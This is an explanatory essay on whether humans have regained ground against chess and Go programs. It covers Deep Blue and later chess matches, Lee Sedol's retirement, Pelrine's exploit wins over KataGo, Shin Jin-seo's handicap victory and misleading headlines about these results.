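In the experiment, the grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied the moves AlphaZero had chosen in them. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts, and all four found AlphaZero's moves more often than they had at first. The researchers did not explain the concepts in words, so the players had to work them out from the moves alone.

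The study tested only four players on a small set of positions each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers compared the players only with their own earlier scores, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to the exercise. Players also scored higher for agreeing with a program, as they do on the Decision Quality Index in Go. The study is still good evidence that top players can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples. The researchers did not test whether the players won more games afterwards or did better against programs.

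### Why a win over a chatbot is different

In July 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, beat ChatGPT in an online game without losing a piece. This doesn't show that humans have regained ground against chess programs, because ChatGPT, although newer than AlphaZero and Leela, was far weaker at chess in 2025 than the programs that had been beating grandmasters for two decades. It is trained mainly to predict text. It can recite opening theory and explain a plan, but it has no built-in search of future positions like the one that makes chess programs strong.

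Carlsen's game is also too old to show how well the chatbots of 2026 play, because companies have since released much more capable models. Any new match would have to specify whether the chatbot may use other software, because one that can run Stockfish could beat every human player by playing Stockfish's moves.

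## Do these results weaken the claim of a turning point?

The human wins since 2023 refute the claim that Go programs became unbeatable in 2016 or 2017, but not the more modest claim that people stopped winning games without a handicap by ordinary play. People who call those years decisive mean different things. Grace chose 2017 as a reasonable date for when programs overtook the best human player. The Korea Times wrote that the 2016 match transformed public perceptions of AI, which would still be true if Lee Sedol had won a rematch.

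Lee Sedol submitted his letter of retirement on 19 November 2019, aged 36, after 24 years as a professional (American Go E-Journal, *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide*, 2019). He told the news agency Yonhap that programs had made him realise he would not be at the top even as the world's number one, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He also thought his one win over AlphaGo was probably due to a bug. A month later he beat HanDol when given two stones but lost to it without them, so he presumably meant that nobody could beat programs on even terms.

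The claim of a turning point combines at least four claims: that a program beat the best player for the first time, that people never again won even games by ordinary play, that nobody could beat the programs by any means, and that human skill stopped improving or stopped mattering. Each would take a different kind of result to refute.

### The first defeat of the best player

Shin Jin-seo's match and Kellin Pelrine's wins don't weaken the claim of a turning point, because no later result can undo a first defeat or change its date. To refute the claim, someone would have to show that the loser was not the best player or that the conditions were unfair. The date is somewhat open to argument. Ke Jie was the top-ranked player when he lost to AlphaGo in May 2017, but he had already lost three fast online games to it around the new year, and many people would count Lee's defeat in 2016.

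A first defeat is also weaker evidence of a turning point than people often assume. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost to an improved version 2.5–3.5 in 1997, which left him ahead 6.5–5.5 over the twelve games. In the years that followed, humans and machines were much more evenly matched than 1997's reputation as the year machines overtook humans at chess suggests.

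### Chess after Deep Blue

People continued to win chess games against strong programs without a handicap for eight years after 1997, so a claim that year that they never would again would have been wrong. The table shows the best-known matches, with the human player's score first.

| Date | Match | Score | Player's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik v. Deep Fritz | 4–4 | 2, 4, 2 |
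| January–February 2003 | Garry Kasparov v. Deep Junior | 3–3 | 1, 4, 1 |
| November 2003 | Garry Kasparov v. X3D Fritz | 2–2 | 1, 2, 1 |
| June 2005 | Michael Adams v. Hydra | 0.5–5.5 | 0, 1, 5 |
| November–December 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik v. Deep Fritz | 2–4 | 0, 4, 2 |

Kramnik, who had succeeded Kasparov as world champion, was the clear favourite in his 2002 match against Fritz. He scored three points from the first four games by exchanging pieces and winning in simplified positions that the program played badly. Fritz's team then used two rest days to change the program's openings so that the queens stayed on the board. According to *Fritz Defends to Draw Game 8 and the Match!* (2002), a report by ChessBase, which sells Fritz, Kramnik blundered in the fifth game and resigned the sixth in a position he could have defended.

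Kasparov's match with Deep Junior was just as close. He won the first game but lost the third after taking risks when short of time. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) reported that in the last game he gave up material for the initiative and then, strangely, offered a draw.

The players and programs tied 9–9 over the 18 games of the three matches in 2002 and 2003, with four wins each. That score is compatible with the players being anywhere from about 110 Elo points weaker than the programs to about 110 points stronger. In the next two matches in the table, the players scored 2.5 out of 12 without winning a game, which corresponds to being about 230 points weaker.

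The score of Adams's match probably exaggerates Hydra's strength, although the world's seventh-ranked player did so badly that the match looks like the end of the contest. In ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), the chess writer Mig Greengard said Adams had tried to play normal chess with no apparent special preparation. Adams also had no copy of Hydra to study. The statistician Jeff Sonas, allowing for the small number of games, estimated Hydra's performance at about 2850, compared with 2806 for Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851, so by this estimate Hydra had only just drawn level with the best human player ever.

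The English grandmaster John Nunn wrote that a team event in Bilbao the year before had already looked bleak for the humans. Fritz impressed him most there, scoring 3.5 out of 4 against three grandmasters while running on an ordinary laptop. But after Adams's defeat, the former FIDE champion Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in November 2005, the last known human win over a top program under normal tournament conditions.

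By then, some observers had already accepted that computers were better at chess. A week after Adams lost, Princeton CITP's blog post *Chess Computer Crushes Elite Human Player* argued that it was time to admit this. Before his 2006 match, Kramnik said that if he won, it would probably be the last time a human beat a computer, according to Chess Daily News' *Position after 37.Kf3*. He lost 2–4, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006), and overlooked a checkmate in one move in the second game. The Washington Times (2006) wrote that humanity had already resigned itself to the machines' "clear edge". Engadget's *Computer beats world chess champion, moving on to poker and go* declared human supremacy over, nine years after Deep Blue's victory.

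### Did Go have such a period?

Go players had no comparable period against the strongest program. After beating Lee 4–1, AlphaGo won sixty online games in a row and then beat Ke Jie 3–0. To match the chess results, top professionals would have had to win about half their games without a handicap against AlphaGo's successors in 2018 or 2019, and none did. In early 2019 HanDol won all its games against five leading South Korean players, though it was not the best program of its time.

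The chess players who drew their matches in 2002 and 2003 may have done so partly because their opponents were weaker than Deep Blue, which IBM had dismantled. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second. Fritz searched around 3.5 million in 2002, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The gap in strength must have been much smaller than the gap in speed, since a later Fritz beat the world champion searching only 8 million.

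The closest parallel in Go is Song Tae-gon's account of winning and losing online games against the first version of HanDol, released in December 2017. If other professionals did as well, they may have been roughly even with second-rank programs for about a year, until January 2019 at the latest. But Song gave no score, and informal online games are much weaker evidence than Kasparov's games for a million-dollar prize fund.

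Conditions also favoured the chess players. Kramnik insisted on receiving a copy of Fritz months before the 2002 match. In long games he could adjourn overnight and analyse the position with his copy. Lee prepared for AlphaGo by studying an older version's games against Fan Hui. Perhaps Lee would have done better with the same access as Kramnik, but it is hard to believe that months of practice would have turned 0–60 into an even score.

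Draws make the two games even harder to compare. More than half of the 18 chess games in 2002 and 2003 were drawn, and all of Kramnik's points in 2006 came from draws. With a komi of 7.5 points, Go has no draws, so a somewhat weaker Go player cannot protect the score by playing for them.

Chess players did not really recover after 1997. They had been about level with Deep Blue over two matches, stayed level with other programs for several years and then fell behind. The 1997 match came near the start of the shift in the programs' favor. In Go, human players' results only got worse after the famous AlphaGo match, so 2016 or 2017 is a much better date for the turning point in Go than 1997 is in chess.

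If a professional beat a top program running normal search in an even game, without using an exploit, that one win would refute the claim that people no longer win such games by ordinary play. A score near 50% over many games would show that the change had reversed. Neither has happened since Ke Jie's defeat. Ryan Li's win over an experimental program in 2024 doesn't qualify, because that program was far weaker than KataGo. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quoted Shin as saying before his match that winning an even game was "currently impossible".

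### Dating a change by an interval

The chess results suggest dating such a change to a range of years rather than to one match. AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's work on Go, has done this by estimating how long programs took to progress from the level of a human beginner to above that of the best human.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to cross that range, from 1957 to 2006. The first complete chess program appeared in 1957, and an unsourced diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec rates it at around 800, roughly beginner level. In 2006, the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, passing Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts does not use 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, as the end date because that win does not imply that Deep Blue was the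 better player overall.

The first Go program dates from 1968, and programs were better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest. Grace estimated a period of more than 30 years from that point to 2017. The 1987 date is based on informed guesses, since early programs seldom played in tournaments and had no ratings.

The chess end date is less precise than it looks, because the Swedish list rates programs, FIDE rates people, and the two lists may not line up exactly. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by about 656 points between 2006 and July 2020, or 47 a year. At that rate, an error of 100 points in how the lists line up would move the end date by about two years. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* instead gives 2005, when the program Shredder 9 surpassed human levels on an ordinary processor, but it uses the same Swedish list, so it is not an independent check. The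 match results are independent and agree fairly well, with players level with programs in 2003 and clearly behind by 2006.

The year in which programs overtook people also depends on the time limit. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, 3–1 in blitz, but Anand won their two games at tournament speed 1.5–0.5. Programs overtook people at fast chess well before they did at slow chess.

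These long intervals mostly measure how long programs took to improve from beginner to master. A turning point concerns the last part of that improvement, which could be measured from a program's first win over the best player to the last human win in an even game. In chess at tournament speed, that took between nine and ten years, from Deep Blue's first win over Kasparov in 1996 to Ponomariov's win in 2005. In Go, AlphaGo first beat Lee and then lost to him in the same week. If Song's wins over HanDol count, the interval was at least 21 months, still much shorter than in chess.

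The date of the last human win is an imperfect end point because it depends on how often people play against programs. Even with a 22% chance of winning each of the twelve chess games against Hydra and Fritz in 2005 and 2006, top players would have won none of them about 5% of the time. Hardly anyone staged such matches after 2006, so nobody found out how quickly that chance fell to almost zero.

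David Levy, a veteran of computer chess, anticipated this problem. After Adams lost, he proposed that the human should start with an extra pawn, at whatever speed made the match fair. As programs improved, organisers would slow the games down and eventually add a second pawn. Such a series could still measure the gap after humans had no hope of winning without a handicap, and it would show the handicap rising or falling over time instead of a single turning point. Larry Kaufman later did something close to this with Leela's odds games. Go has no comparable series, though yearly matches like Shin's could become one if the organisers kept the conditions the same.

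### Could anyone beat the programs at all?

The claim that nobody could beat the strongest programs in the years after AlphaGo is false, because one repeatable win by any method is enough to refute it. Pelrine won 14 of 15 even games against a KataGo bot in 2023, and he beat a repaired network in July 2024, so the first repairs had not made the program unbeatable. Nobody has published a comparable test of KataGo's 2026 networks, and it could still turn out that nobody can beat them.

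Lee's comment about a bug suggests that he never thought AlphaGo was flawless. He seems to have considered it unbeatable in practice, because nobody could trigger such a mistake on purpose. Pelrine's wins matter more for this claim than Lee's 2016 win because Pelrine could repeat them.

Exploits are not always easy to distinguish from ordinary play. Kramnik's plan in 2002 also relied on a weakness of his opponent. ChessBase's *The Berlin Wall Holds. Short Draw in Game 1* (2002) said after the first game that he had exposed a clear flaw in Fritz, which its team had no way to fix during the match. One test is whether the same moves would be good against a strong human. Kramnik's wins in 2002 count as ordinary chess by this test, because simplifying into a slightly better endgame is also a sound way to beat a grandmaster. Pelrine's wins don't count as ordinary Go, because a player who built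 a small group deep inside a professional's territory and tried to surround the stones around it would usually lose.

### Did human skill stop improving or mattering?

The claim that human skill stopped improving is false at least for the opening in Go, where professionals' moves got measurably better after 2016. In chess, *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024), a study of 2.8 million decisions by elite players, says that AI has arguably enhanced human performance instead of supplanting it. AI Impacts similarly thinks the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, is probably higher than it would have been without programs to learn from. That is plausible, but ratings only compare players with each other, so the record is weak evidence of better play.

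Whether human skill still matters is a separate question. If it didn't, we would expect fewer players and smaller audiences. But Stafford reports in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people play chess than ever before, with a large increase in younger players, particularly younger female players, and that the world championship has a bigger audience both in person and online. Strong programs therefore did not end interest in human chess, though the boom could have other causes and doesn't show that programs helped. The same may not be true of Go.

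Go's popularity doesn't refute Lee's reason for retiring, though. He said that being number one no longer meant being the best, which was a sensible reason to stop for someone who had cared about being the best. Shin accepted that the programs were stronger, but told reporters before his match that it would be meaningful if he could narrow the gap. The two players disagreed about what makes a game worth playing, and match results can't settle that disagreement.

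### How much do the human wins matter?

Pelrine's wins are the best reason to think the old claims about 2016 and 2017 went too far. For years, programs proved their strength against professionals, other programs and copies of themselves, but these opponents didn't set out to build rings of stones. If so many games failed to expose one severe weakness, winning them could not rule out others. The matches therefore didn't justify inferring, as some people did in 2017, that the best programs had no serious weaknesses.

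This argument is right about reliability, but Pelrine's discovery of a way to beat KataGo did not make professionals stronger against it in normal games. The earlier matches tested whether the best humans could beat programs by playing good Go, and they still cannot. AlphaGo probably had the same flaw, since it used similar networks, but DeepMind retired it before anyone could try to exploit it.

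The case for dismissing the human wins is that in neither kind did a person outplay a top program from an equal start. Shin started with an 18-point lead, and by asking for it he conceded that he was the weaker player. Pelrine used a method that another program had found. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* joked in 2023 that people apparently had no chance alone but could do well if they obeyed a computer's orders.

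A human who takes a handicap accepts that the program is stronger, but handicap games also measure how far programs have moved ahead since 2017. Shin's two wins make some analysts' estimate of six stones look much too high, at least when the best player has plenty of time and the program has little. The wins don't put the turning point itself in doubt.

The objection about computer help is also too broad. If preparing with a program disqualified a win, Kramnik's two wins over Fritz in 2002 wouldn't count, and neither would Shin's second game, which began with a long sequence he had learned from programs. The humans who beat Hydra in a 2005 tournament are a different case because they used laptops during the games, whereas Pelrine had no such help during his. His wins show that a prepared person could beat KataGo, although he probably would not have found the method without the program that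 discovered it.

### What the headlines left out

Many readers see only the headlines about these results, and a headline that omits the conditions of a win can mislead them about what kind of win it was. PC Gamer reported in a 2023 headline that a human had beaten an AI at Go, which sounds like a recovery in ordinary play. The article described the exploit and the computer's part in finding it, but also included the joke that "every comeback has to start somewhere".

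In September 2026 PC Gamer reported that Shin had become the first human to defeat KataGo. But PC Gamer had reported Pelrine's 14 wins over KataGo three years earlier, so the claim could be true only of official matches.

The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat* mentioned the two-stone handicap only in the text. The Korea Times used the headline "Humans strike back" and explained the handicap in its opening paragraphs. Someone who read only either headline could reasonably conclude that a human had won on even terms. The International Business Times headline gave the 4.5-point margin of Shin's second game but left out his head start. That makes it look as if he outplayed KataGo by 4.5 points, when KataGo had gained 14 points on him during the game.

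It takes only a few words to avoid this. Korea JoongAng Daily included the handicap in its headline, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

Reports have also exaggerated in the other direction. In *Go champion quits because of "unbeatable" AI*, ITPro reported in 2019 that Lee was the only human ever to have beaten an AI Go player. In fact, people had been beating Go programs for decades before AlphaGo. CNN made the much narrower claim that AlphaGo had lost only once in competition. A reader who believed ITPro would have greatly overestimated how surprising Pelrine's and Shin's wins were.
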